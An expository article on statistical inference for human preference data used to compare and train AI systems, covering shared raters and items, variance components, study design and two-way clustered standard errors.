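# Statistical inference on human preference data when raters and items are shared

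## Why preference votes are not independent

Human preference data record which outputs of AI systems people prefer. Usually, a person reads a prompt (a question or instruction to a language model) and two responses to it, then votes for the better response. Developers use these votes to decide which of two systems is better and to train models that predict what people will like. For both uses, they need to know how far the results would hold with other people and other prompts. The textbook formulas for estimating this assume that votes are independent, but real votes seldom are. One person casts many votes and one prompt receives many, and votes that share a person or a prompt tend to agree with each other more than unrelated votes do.

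### The vote and its two uses

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, since political positions can change. The person preferred GPT-4's response. The vote records that preference, but not how strong it was or whether the correct name or the advice decided it.

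A *rater* is the person who votes, also called an annotator, labeller or judge. An *item* is the prompt together with the responses shown.

To compare system A with system B, an analyst codes each vote as a *preference score*, +1 for B and −1 for A, and averages the scores. An average of zero means the systems tied, and an average of 0.10 means B won 55% of the votes and A won 45%.

With many systems, as on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, one average no longer does the job. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system i a score θ_i and sets

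P(i beats j) = σ(θ_i − θ_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A win rate of 55% corresponds to a score difference of about 0.2. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so an analyst has to fix the scale's zero point, for instance by setting one system's score to zero.

Both the model and the concern about dependence long predate language models. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) uses as a running example a survey in which 303 Vienna students compared six foreign universities two at a time, for a total of fifteen pairs. London beat Paris by 186 votes to 91, with 26 students undecided. Cattelan notes that the outcomes would be independent if a different person made each comparison, but may well be dependent when one person makes several. For example, a student's dislike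 of big cities would affect all of that student's comparisons involving London or Paris.

The second use of votes is to train a *reward model*, a network that gives a response a score, which then guides the training of a language model. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, y_w for the response that won the vote and y_l for the one that lost. The usual method puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the network to make the following loss small over n votes:

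L(r) = −(1/n) Σ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ).

When the network scores both responses equally, a vote adds log 2, about 0.69, to the sum. The vote adds 0.13 if the winner scores 2 points higher than the loser, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training therefore raises winners' scores and lowers losers' scores, most strongly where the network scores the loser far above the winner. Liu and colleagues explain that developers often build the network by replacing the final layer of a trained language model with one that outputs a single number.

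The sum in this loss comes from multiplying the probabilities of all the votes and taking the logarithm. Multiplying them assumes that the votes are independent, which is doubtful for votes by one rater on one prompt, such as comparisons taken from a single ranking of several responses.

### A model of shared raters and items

A simple way to describe the dependence is to split each preference score into parts:

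Y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + e_ij.

Here Y_ij is the score that rater j gives item i, and μ is the average over all raters and items. The *item effect* a_i is the amount by which item i departs from that average, and the *rater effect* b_j is the same for rater j. The remainder e_ij is part chance, since the same rater might vote differently tomorrow, and part interaction between rater and item, such as a lawyer's particular view of one legal question. A single vote for each pair of rater and item isn't enough to separate these two parts. *DEPART* (2026), a study of 7 language models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, omits the three-way interaction from its model because it has only one observation in each cell and so can't separate that interaction from noise.

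It is easy to misread b_j as leniency. Suppose a rater privately marks responses out of ten and adds two points to everything. Both responses go up by two and the vote stays the same. The difficulty of a prompt cancels in a similar way if it hurts both systems equally. What survives in b_j is a leaning towards one system: this rater likes short answers, say, and B writes short answers. Likewise a_i measures how much better B does on this item than it does on average, perhaps because the item asks for code and B is good at code. (A habit of clicking the left-hand response would also enter b_j if B always stood on the left, which is one reason to shuffle the sides.)

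Removing differences in difficulty between prompts can make differences between models easier to detect. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six open language models on the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Their accuracies lay between 24% and 29%. A test of whether the six differed gave a p-value (the smaller, the stronger the evidence of a difference) of 0.013 when it ignored which question each score belonged to, and about 0.0005 when it removed the differences in difficulty between questions. A preference vote also removes prompt difficulty, because the rater sees both responses to the same prompt. But it cannot remove a_i and b_j, because they are variation in B's advantage over A, which is what the analyst wants to measure.

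Take an example with invented numbers. Twenty raters each judge the same 50 items, which gives 1,000 votes. B wins 550 of them, so the mean preference score is 0.10. The *variance components*, the shares of the variance of votes that come from items, from raters and from the remainder, are these:

| Source | Variance component | Standard deviation | B's win rate, from one standard deviation below average to one above |
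|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.20 | 0.45 | 33% to 77% |
| Raters | 0.05 | 0.22 | 44% to 66% |
| Remainder | 0.75 | 0.87 | |

The variance components add up to 1.00, which is close to the exact variance of 0.99 for scores of +1 and −1 with a mean of 0.10. In this invented dataset, the items differ a good deal, with B losing clearly on some and winning easily on others. The raters differ less.

To judge whether B is better than A, we test a claim called the *null hypothesis*, here that μ is zero and raters on average have no preference between the two. The *p-value* is the probability of getting a mean at least as far from zero as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. The *false-positive rate* is how often a test declares a difference when there is none, and it should equal the level the analyst states, commonly 5%.

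An analyst who treats the 1,000 votes as independent divides the variance by the number of votes and takes the square root to get the standard error, the typical distance between the observed mean and the true mean. Here it is √(1/1,000), or 0.032. The observed mean of 0.10 is therefore 3.2 standard errors from zero, with p about 0.002, which looks like strong evidence for B.

In the additive model, if the remainders are independent of one another, two votes on the same item by different raters have a correlation of 0.20 because they share a_i. Two votes by the same rater on different items have a correlation of 0.05 because they share b_j. Votes with neither in common are uncorrelated. The 1,000 votes form 499,500 pairs, of which 9,500 share an item and 24,500 share a rater, together about 7% of all pairs. The naive formula sets all 34,000 of these correlations to zero. Each is small, but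 all are positive, so they accumulate instead of averaging out, and the correct standard error is larger than 0.032. How much larger depends on the number of raters and items as well as the number of votes.

The model adds up effects, which is an approximation because a vote takes only two values. Mandujano Reyes faced the same difficulty with answers that are either right or wrong. A rank-based test agreed closely with the linear analysis on the MMLU-Pro data, and he advises analysts to check for this agreement each time rather than assume it.

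### Crossed and nested designs

In a *crossed* design, the same raters judge the same items. The design is *fully crossed* if every rater judges every item, as in the example. Many real collections are only partly crossed, meaning that each rater judges some of the items and several raters judge each item.

In a *nested* design, each item belongs to only one rater, or each rater to only one item. On a website where visitors type in their own questions and vote on the answers, items are nested in raters. Two votes can share a rater, but two raters practically never share an item. Raters are nested in items when each item has its own small panel of raters who see no other items. In the extreme case, 1,000 raters each cast one vote on a prompt nobody else sees. No two votes then share a rater or an item, and the naive standard error is right, at least if the analyst drew raters and prompts independently.

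Items can also be nested in larger groups. For example, a system that misreads a passage can get several questions about it wrong. Mandujano Reyes reports that Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found standard errors on benchmarks with such groups up to three times as large as those that ignore the grouping. In Mandujano Reyes's own simulations, the ratio averaged between 1.4 and 2.1, and it was highest where the grouping was strongest and the groups were largest. Preference data can be grouped in a similar way, for instance when successive turns of one conversation are entered as separate prompts.

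### Fixed and random factors

Whether the standard error should include variation between items depends on what the analyst wants to claim. A factor is *random* if its members are a sample and the claim is about the population they came from, and *fixed* if the claim is only about those members. Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, lists five definitions in use and points out that a factor can be fixed under some of them and random under others. This section uses the sampling definition. Almost everyone treats raters as random, since a finding about twenty particular people is of little interest to anyone else. Items are less often treated this way.

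In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), a critique of statistics in language research, the psychologist Herbert Clark argued for treating items as random effects. He used an example from Edmund Coleman, which *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells. Suppose that people handle nouns and verbs equally well in some task, such as spelling. One experimenter, who believes that nouns are easier, tests a group of people on randomly drawn nouns and verbs and finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns. A second experimenter, who believes the opposite, draws other words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Neither has cheated, and each could get the same result again with new participants and the same words, because the first happened to draw easy nouns and the second easy verbs. Their statistics accounted for the sampling of people but not the sampling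 of words.

The 50 prompts in the example are in the same position as those words. They may happen to suit B. If the analyst then recruits 2,000 raters instead of 20, the result for those 50 prompts will be very precise, but the analyst will know hardly more than before about prompts in general.

Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments to measure how much the fallacy inflates false positives. They examined the two customary tests, one of which treats only the participants as random and the other only the words. In extreme cases, the false-positive rate of either test was at least ten times the intended rate, so a nominal 5% would become 50% or more. These cases are not typical, but they show that the tests err toward too many false positives. A quarter of a century after Clark's critique, Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to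 deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, credited it with a profound effect on how researchers in language and memory analysed their data, though their subtitle also refers to "common misconceptions".

Other fields were slower to treat stimuli as a random factor. For *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) drew 100 brain-imaging experiments at random. In 63 of them, the researchers showed participants several pictures, words or other stimuli and clearly meant to generalise beyond these. Yet Westfall and his colleagues knew of no original study in the field that treated both participants and stimuli as crossed random factors. In their simulations with moderate variation between stimuli, a correct analysis cut the standardised effect (the estimate divided by its uncertainty) by 17% on average when 16 people saw 64 stimuli,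 and by 67% when 64 people saw 16 stimuli. Ignoring variation between prompts is therefore most misleading when a study has many raters and few prompts, which is a tempting design wherever raters are easier to find than good prompts. Yarkoni later extended the criticism to psychology as a whole in *The generalizability crisis*, where he argues that few researchers treat tasks or research sites as random factors, though they routinely treat participants that way.

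Ball and colleagues applied the argument to language models. They asked GPT-4 to count how often one word occurred in a random list made up of two words, with 500 trials for each version of the task. On lists of twenty words, it was right 48% of the time with one wording of the question and 76% with another. When they kept the first wording but replaced "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra", accuracy fell to 30%. The usual margin of error for 500 trials at 48% is about 4 points, but it covers only the sampling of lists, so it badly understates how much the result depends on seemingly trivial choices. These figures are accuracies rather than preferences and come from one old model, but they give reason to doubt that B's advantage over A will stay the same from one set of prompts to the next.

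Item effects can reasonably be treated as part of the result, instead of its uncertainty, when the prompts are the whole population of interest. For example, a company may have 50 requests that its assistant must handle, or a contract may name a benchmark and a pass mark. Gelman gives the parallel example of five medical treatments that are the only ones in existence, which common definitions class as fixed. Westfall and colleagues likewise counted an experiment among the 63 only if its stimuli did not exhaust the population the researchers had in mind. On this view, the standard error in the example with 20 raters excludes the item component of 0.20. It still includes the rater component, unless those raters are also the only people whose opinions count.

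The argument is sound for the narrow claim, but few people keep to that claim. *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"*, a published comment on Gelman's paper, gives the example of the 50 American states. They are all the states there are, yet an economist who uses them to look for a general law will think of them as part of a larger, hypothetical population. Similarly, a table of benchmark results correctly describes performance on a fixed set of prompts, but hardly anyone consults it to learn about those prompts alone. Miller's guide therefore treats test questions as draws from a "super-population" of possible questions. The items in the example also count as random, because a developer who asks whether B is better than A wants to know about prompts that users have yet to write.

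## Planning the collection: how many raters, how many items, and who judges what

The naive standard error of 0.032 for 20 raters and 50 items is too small, and the additive model gives the correct one. Averaging the model over all 1,000 votes yields

Ȳ = μ + ā + b̄ + ē,

where Ȳ is the observed mean, ā the average of the 50 item effects, b̄ the average of the 20 rater effects and ē the average of the 1,000 remainders. By chance, none of these three averages is exactly zero. The average of I independent effects has one I-th of the variance of a single effect, and the variances of independent quantities add up. For a fully crossed design with I items and J raters, this gives

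Var(Ȳ) = σ_a²/I + σ_b²/J + σ_e²/(IJ),

where σ_a², σ_b² and σ_e² are the variance components of items, raters and the remainder. In the example, the variance is 0.20/50 + 0.05/20 + 0.75/1,000 = 0.0040 + 0.0025 + 0.00075, or 0.00725. The standard error is its square root, 0.085. The mean of 0.10 is therefore only 1.2 standard errors from zero, with p about 0.24, and the evidence for B that looked strong is weak.

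The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent votes that would give the same precision. A single vote has a variance of about 1.00, so the effective number for the 1,000 votes the developer paid for is 1.00/0.00725, or about 138.

### Four ways to buy 1,000 votes

The formula also covers designs that are not fully crossed, provided every rater casts the same number of votes and every item receives the same number. The last term then becomes σ_e²/n, where n is the number of votes. With the same variance components, 1,000 votes can give very different precision:

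| Raters | Items | Votes per rater | Votes per item | Item term | Rater term | Remainder term | Standard error | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 0.0040 | 0.0025 | 0.00075 | 0.085 | 138 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0025 | 0.00075 | 0.059 | 290 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 20 | 0.0040 | 0.00005 | 0.00075 | 0.069 | 208 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | 0.00075 | 0.032 | 1,000 |

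With 50 items and 1,000 raters, the item term makes up 83% of the variance, so recruiting more raters would barely reduce it. With 20 raters and 1,000 items, the rater term makes up 72%. If those 20 raters continue until they have cast 10,000 votes, each on a new prompt, the standard error falls only from 0.059 to 0.051. It can never fall below √(0.05/20), or 0.05, because these 20 people, taken together, lean slightly towards one system compared with people in general, and more votes from them only measure that lean more precisely.

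The same result can be written in a form that is handier for planning. If each item receives K votes and each rater casts m, then

effective votes = n / (0.20K + 0.05m + 0.75)

for the variance components of the example. Each further vote per item adds 0.20 to the denominator, and each further vote per rater adds 0.05. With K = 20 and m = 50 the denominator is 7.25, which gives the 138 votes again.

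Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a true mean of 0.10 at the 5% level. This requires a standard error of at most 0.10/2.8, or 0.036 (2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance). With one vote per item and ten per rater, the denominator is 1.45, and about 1,140 votes from 114 raters are enough. The fully crossed collection that reaches the same precision with the fewest votes has about 80 raters and 320 items, or nearly 26,000 votes. It needs fewer raters and far fewer prompts, so it could make sense where good prompts are scarce and votes are almost free.

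Costs can enter the calculation directly. Say that writing a prompt costs c_a, recruiting and training a rater costs c_b, and the number of votes is already settled. The most precise design for a given sum then has

I/J = √( σ_a² c_b / (σ_b² c_a) ).

If an item costs $10 and a rater costs $40, the best ratio in the example is four items per rater. The ratio depends on the square roots of the variance components and the costs, so a moderate error in any of them doesn't change the plan much.

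In practice, votes are rarely split so evenly, and on crowdsourcing platforms a few people may cast many of them. The rater term is then σ_b² times the sum of the squared shares of votes. If one of 20 raters casts half of the votes and the other 19 divide the rest equally, this sum is 0.26 instead of 0.05, equivalent to having fewer than four equally active raters. With 1,000 items, the standard error would rise from 0.059 to 0.119. Capping the number of votes per person prevents this and has little downside.

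### Who judges what

Under the additive model, the variance depends on how many votes each rater and each item contributes, not on which raters judge which items. But the assignment can confound the effects of raters and items. If only programmers judge the code prompts, a preference for B on code may come from the prompts or from the programmers, and no analysis of those votes can separate the two explanations. Random assignment prevents a systematic link between raters and items. If prompts require expertise, the developer can assign them at random among qualified raters, but the conclusion then applies only to qualified raters.

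Some overlap between the items raters judge is also worthwhile. One vote per item gives the most precise mean for a given number of votes, but the item component then can't be separated from the remainder. With 20 raters, collecting two votes on each of 500 items instead of one vote on each of 1,000 raises the standard error only from 0.059 to 0.060. The analyst can then measure how far two people agree about the same item, estimate the item component, and plan the next collection better.

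### Estimating variance components from a pilot

All these calculations need variance components, which a developer can estimate from a small fully crossed pilot. Suppose 10 raters each judge the same 30 items. The variance of the 30 item averages is about σ_a² + σ_e²/10, because the items differ and each average includes the mean of 10 remainders. Rater effects don't contribute, because they shift every item average equally. Similarly, the variance of the 10 rater averages is about σ_b² + σ_e²/30.

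To estimate σ_e², the analyst takes each vote, subtracts its item average and its rater average, and adds back the overall mean. The sum of the squared results, divided by 29 × 9, is the estimate. If it comes to 0.75, and the item and rater averages have variances of 0.275 and 0.075, then

σ_a² = 0.275 − 0.75/10 = 0.20 and σ_b² = 0.075 − 0.75/30 = 0.05.

When raters judge only some of the items, these subtractions are less straightforward, so analysts usually fit the model by restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which finds the variance components that make the observed differences most probable.

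Estimates from a pilot are rough, especially for raters, because there are few of them. If the effects are roughly normal, the standard error in this pilot is about 0.07 for the item component and about 0.035 for the rater component, which is more than two thirds of the rater component's value. With only five raters, about one pilot in seven would give an estimate of zero or below for the rater component, even though the true value is 0.05. A planner who trusted that estimate would hire a handful of people and ask each for thousands of votes. It is safer to repeat the calculation with a rater component two or three times the estimate and check whether the design is still adequate.

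Putting estimated components into the formula for a different design is the central idea of *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book on psychological measurement. Its users call estimating the components a *G-study* and projecting to a new design a *D-study* (D for decision). The theory allows for any number of sources of variation, such as occasions or instructions, and for interactions between them.

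A variance component may be much larger or smaller than a planner expects. *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (2017) applied the theory to a test of teachers' strategic knowledge, scored by human raters. On one of the two dimensions tested, the interaction between teachers and test items accounted for almost 60% of the variance, and the raters for very little. On the other, the interaction accounted for 32% and the raters for about 2%. To measure those teachers better, the researchers would need more items, because extra raters would hardly help.

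### Total Evaluation Error: a decomposition with language models as judges

Solomon Messing applies generalizability theory to AI evaluation in a framework he calls Total Evaluation Error. In the main application in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three language models, rather than people, judged whether responses were safe. Four AI systems produced the responses by answering 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, which left 141 items after three refusals were dropped. The judges worked under several wordings of their instructions and repeated their judgments.

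Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety score, and the interaction between judges and items for another 16.7%. Differences between items within a hazard category contributed 20.8%, and the interaction between judges and instruction wording 12.4%. Repeating the same judgment under the same conditions produced noise in individual scores but less than 0.5% of the variance of the average. In this application and one on political ideology, naive standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. (In the example with 20 raters and 50 items, the naive standard error is 63% smaller.)

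Messing then projected the standard error for 360 possible designs. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Nine times as many independent observations would have cut it by 67%. The full design, with five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions, reduced it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

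Messing also gives an example of the error that remains however many votes are collected. In simulations on Chatbot Arena matches, the usual 95% confidence interval for a single judge with a single wording contained the average over all judges and wordings about as often as it should with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The interval had narrowed around that one judge's opinion.

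A study with human raters should not reuse these percentages. With only three judges, the estimate of how much judges in general differ is very uncertain, although the judge-related terms stayed between 68% and 83% of the variance when Messing left out one judge at a time. The percentages also change with the task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key and no judges, differences between questions within a subject category made up 72% of the variance. The method still applies to human raters, as does Messing's advice to run the pilot on the task in question.

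### When raters disagree differently on different items

The interaction part of the remainder adds fairly little error to the mean score as long as each vote comes from a new pairing of rater and item, because it then averages out over all n votes. If the 20 raters judged the same 50 items a second time, the chance part of the remainder would shrink but the interaction would not. Even if the whole remainder vanished, the standard error would fall only from 0.085 to 0.081.

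Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked whether disagreement in preference data comes from the items, the annotators or the format of the task. They took 720 prompts with two responses each from a dataset published by Anthropic, and recruited 33 annotators in a graduate computer science course. Two annotators judged each item in two formats. In one, they rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better response, or neither, and marked how much better it was.

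Overall agreement was similar in the two formats. Two annotators made the same choice 59% of the time when they compared the responses directly, and 54% of the time when Dsouza and Kovatchev derived the choice from separate ratings. But annotators disagreed mostly on different items in each format. The correlation between the amount of disagreement on an item in one format and in the other was only 0.2. Dsouza and Kovatchev concluded that very few items are ambiguous in every format, and that difficulty depends more on task design than on the items.

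This conclusion is stronger than two annotators per item can support. Suppose half of the items are clear and the other half are toss-ups on which each person votes at random, and the same items are toss-ups in both formats. Two annotators will agree by chance on about half of the toss-ups in each format. Disagreement in one format would then have a correlation of only 0.33 with disagreement in the other, even though ambiguity is entirely a property of the items. The evidence on the choice of annotators is also of limited use here because it compares people with language models, not with each other. There is better support for the more modest claim that the same person gives different answers in different formats. The annotators' direct choices matched the choices derived from their own ratings only 60% of the time, so a developer should settle on one format before the pilot and keep to it.

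*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) gives clearer evidence of interaction, though again from language models. Nine language models rated social media comments by answering ten survey questions about hate speech. Sachdeva and Boudol used a Rasch model, a relative of the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of a more hateful rating depend on the comment, the question and the rater's severity. They then added a term for each pairing of rater and question. Of these 90 terms, 30 differed significantly from zero, when chance alone would produce about five at the 5% level. Survey questions are only loosely analogous to prompts. The comments are a closer match, and a second analysis added a term for each pairing of a rater with the group that a comment targeted, such as Muslims or gay people. Of these 126 terms, 82 were significant.

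Interactions between raters and items need more care when they follow a pattern, such as topic, than when they are specific to one rater and one item. If a rater prefers B on code and A on poetry, that preference affects all of the rater's votes on code, so those votes remain correlated even after the analyst adjusts for the rater's overall average. A developer reporting results by topic therefore needs enough raters within each topic as well as in total.

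### Items or ratings per item: the budget studies

A series of simulation studies examines how to split a fixed number of ratings between more items and more ratings per item. *Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (Wein, Homan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simulator that the later studies build on. It generates human "gold" ratings for a set of items, ratings from a system A that follow the same distribution, and ratings from a system B with some added distortion. A is better by construction, so a good test should detect that A is better with as few ratings as possible.

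Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted the simulator to real datasets and found that the usual handful of ratings per item was not enough for many common measures. One of these is mean absolute error, the average distance between a system's mean rating and the human mean on each item. With 1,000 items, it took at least 25 ratings per item to detect the difference between systems A and B by this measure. For a fixed total number of ratings, as many as 100 per item could be worthwhile. But when they counted the items on which A came closer to the human mean than B, more items with fewer ratings each worked better.

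In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended this to categorical ratings, with similar results. They looked for the smallest total number of ratings that could separate the systems, and for the number of ratings per item that gave the lowest p-value at that total. On DICES, a dataset of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, total variation (the distance between the full distributions of ratings on each item) required 500 ratings, with 80 per item. Accuracy, which compares only the most common rating, required 1,000, with one per item. On a dataset of toxic comments, total variation required 1,000 ratings, with 120 per item, and accuracy required 2,500, with one per item.

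The two measures need different numbers of ratings per item because they estimate different things. Suppose 60% of people would call a comment toxic, and A reproduces this perfectly. One human rating and one rating from A will still differ 48% of the time by chance. A measure that compares distributions item by item needs many ratings on each item to reduce this noise. The mean preference score doesn't, because it is a plain average over all votes. For a given number of votes and raters, a second vote on an old item never reduces the variance of that average more than a vote on a new item would. The advice to collect dozens of ratings per item therefore doesn't apply to a developer who only wants to know which system people prefer on average. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports a similar result for rankings of systems, which were consistently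 more stable with one rating on each of n documents than with two ratings on each of n/2.

All three simulation studies also assume that ratings are independent across items. Homan and colleagues acknowledge this as a key limitation, and note that the assumption would hold for a large pool in which each rater judges at most one item. In the variance formula, the assumption amounts to setting the number of raters equal to the number of votes. A planner who assumed this for 20 raters and 50 items would expect a standard error of 0.069 but get 0.085. With 1,000 items, the planner would expect 0.032 but get 0.059, so the underestimate is larger in the design that otherwise makes the best use of the 20 raters. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) later drop the assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling raters as well as items.

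### What to record

An analyst can correct for dependence only if the data show which votes share a rater or an item. The most important record is a *persistent rater identifier*, a code that stays with one person across items, sessions and batches but need not reveal who the person is. Pandita and colleagues, in their study of multi-level resampling, observe that standard evaluation practice lacks such identifiers. If a platform gives people a new code for each session, one person with ten sessions looks like ten raters, and the rater term in the formula comes out too small.

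Each item also needs an identifier for the exact prompt and pair of responses. If a system generates a new response each time someone uses the same prompt, the prompt and the response should have separate identifiers, because votes on different responses to one prompt are still related. Votes on prompts from the same conversation or source text are related too, so those prompts need a group identifier.

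The developer should also record the rule the software used to assign items to raters, such as "at random, with at most 50 items per person". An analyst can use this rule later, for example to decide which relabellings of the data a permutation test may make. The record should include items that raters saw and skipped. If people who dislike long answers tend to skip prompts with long answers, the missing votes are not a random sample, and an analyst can't tell this from the completed votes alone.

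Finally, the data should record which response stood on the left and where the item came in the rater's session. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, annotators preferred the response in the first position 43% of the time and the one in the second 37%. This gap could have come from a habit of choosing whatever comes first, but separate ratings of the same responses also favoured those in the first position, so Dsouza and Kovatchev could attribute it to quality. A developer who has only preference votes can't make this check, but can randomize the sides for every vote, record the placement, and compare how often each system wins on the left and on the right.

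## Computing standard errors with crossed raters and items

The standard error of 0.085 for 20 raters and 50 items was calculated from variance components given in the example. With real votes, these components are unknown, so an analyst has to estimate the standard error from the votes. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, write that the field lacks a widely accepted standard for analysing human preference data. Other fields have long used two approaches. Economists mostly use *cluster-robust* standard errors, which measure how far votes in the same group vary together, without modelling why. Psychologists and linguists mostly use *mixed-effects models*, which estimate the variance components and calculate the standard error from them.

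### Clustering by item or by rater

The naive calculation takes each vote's *residual*, r_ij = Y_ij − Ȳ, squares it, adds up the squares and divides by n². *One-way clustering* by item adds up the residuals within each item before squaring:

V_item = (1/n²) Σ_i ( Σ_j r_ij )².

Squaring a sum also multiplies each vote's residual by those of the other votes on the item, and these products are mostly positive when the votes lean the same way. Suppose B wins 15 of the 20 votes on an item. The residuals add up to 10 − 20 × 0.10 = 8, so the item contributes 64 to the outer sum, compared with 18.2 if each residual were squared separately. On an item where B wins 11 of 20, the residuals add up to zero, so the item contributes nothing instead of 19.8. These high and low contributions would balance on average if votes were independent, but when items differ, the high ones outweigh the low ones and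 the standard error grows.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed this calculation for language-model benchmarks, with one cluster for each group of related questions. The threefold increase mentioned earlier was on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. On MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into many languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times. The correction can be small or large, even on similar tests, so an analyst has to calculate it each time. Miller also suggests reporting the number of clusters with the number of questions. For preference data, that means reporting the numbers of raters and items as well as votes.

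In a fully crossed collection, clustering by item amounts to averaging the votes on each item and treating the 50 averages as independent observations. In the example, these averages have a variance of about 0.20 + 0.75/20 = 0.2375, so the standard error is √(0.2375/50) ≈ 0.069 and p is about 0.15. Clustering by rater does the same with the 20 rater averages. Their variance is about 0.05 + 0.75/50 = 0.065, so the standard error is √(0.065/20) ≈ 0.057 and p is about 0.08.

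Clustering by item and clustering by rater both give standard errors that are too small. The same 20 people judged every item, so any preference they share shifts all 50 item averages together. Clustering by item uses only the differences between items, so it doesn't account for this shift. Clustering by rater likewise doesn't account for the possibility that the 50 prompts happen to favor B.

A check by Kraus and Kroll has a similar limitation. In their case study, 80 people each judged about ten of 50 questions, and Kraus and Kroll averaged the roughly 16 answers to each question. To show that 800 answers were enough, they plotted the averages from subsets of 100, 300 and 600 answers, which approached those from the full set as the subsets grew. But every subset came from the same 80 people and 50 questions, so the averages would approach those from the full set even if another 80 people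 would have answered quite differently.

### Adding the two and subtracting the overlap

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, give a formula that allows for both kinds of dependence (this Miller is Douglas Miller, an economist). The paper appeared in a journal in 2011 and became one of the most cited in econometrics. Its *two-way clustering* multiplies the residuals of every pair of votes that share a rater or an item, and adds up the products. In practice, the analyst combines three simpler calculations:

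V_two-way = V_item + V_rater − V_vote,

where V_vote is the naive variance.

The last term is necessary to avoid double counting. Suppose 20 raters each vote once on each of 50 items, and consider all ordered pairs of votes, including each vote paired with itself. Then 50 × 20² = 20,000 pairs share an item, and 20 × 50² = 50,000 pairs share a rater. The 1,000 pairs of a vote with itself are in both groups, so adding the groups counts them twice. Subtracting V_vote removes one copy, which leaves 69,000 different pairs. If some raters judged the same item more than once, a variance clustered on each combination of rater and item has to replace V_vote.

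These are the results for the example, if each estimate comes out at its average value:

| Votes that may be correlated | Standard error | p for a mean of 0.10 | False-positive rate of a 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.032 | 0.002 | 47% |
| Same rater | 0.057 | 0.08 | 19% |
| Same item | 0.069 | 0.15 | 11% |
| Same rater or item, estimated | 0.084 | 0.23 | 5.4% |
| Same rater or item, true value | 0.085 | 0.24 | 5% |

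The last column assumes that the mean is roughly normal and that the standard error is the same in every repetition. Under these assumptions, an analyst who ignores the dependence would declare a winner between two equally good systems almost half the time, and one who clusters only by rater would do so about one time in five.

The two-way estimate is slightly too low because it uses residuals instead of the votes' true errors. Subtracting the observed mean removes the raters' common lean from every item's total, so V_item contains no rater variance. Likewise, V_rater contains no item variance. V_vote contains both, so the formula subtracts (0.20 + 0.05)/1,000 too much. The estimate of 0.084 already includes the usual small-sample corrections, which multiply V_item by 50/49 and V_rater by 20/19. Without them it would be 0.082. In a fully crossed collection, an analyst can remove the bias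 by subtracting only the remainder's share, 0.75/1,000, instead of V_vote.

Economists used two-way clustering for years, relying on simulations to justify it. Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch (2018), in *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering*, then proved under general conditions that, as the numbers of raters and items both grow, the distribution of an average approaches a normal distribution and the variance formula converges to the right value. They assume that votes with neither a rater nor an item in common are independent. They also assume *exchangeability*, meaning that relabelling the raters, or the items, leaves the joint distribution of the votes unchanged. This is plausible when raters and prompts are sampled randomly, but it would fail if, say, raters changed their standards as they went along, so that the order of the items mattered.

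The proof allows for missing votes, even when how often people vote is related to what they prefer. It assumes that the share of rater-item pairs with a vote stays above zero as the collection grows. This assumption fits public leaderboards poorly, because almost every pair has no vote. Davezies and colleagues mention a separate proof by James MacKinnon and colleagues, which instead requires the share of pairs without a vote to approach one.

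### When the two-way formula fails

The method's proof relies on the number of raters growing without limit, and 20 is not many. If items are so numerous that only the rater term matters, and rater effects are roughly normal, the ratio of the mean to its standard error follows a t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal. With the usual cutoff of 1.96, a 5% test has a false-positive rate of 6.5% with 20 raters and 12% with five. The analyst should instead use the t cutoffs, which are 2.09 for 20 raters and 2.78 for five. In general, the degrees of freedom should be one less than the smaller of the number of raters and the number of items.

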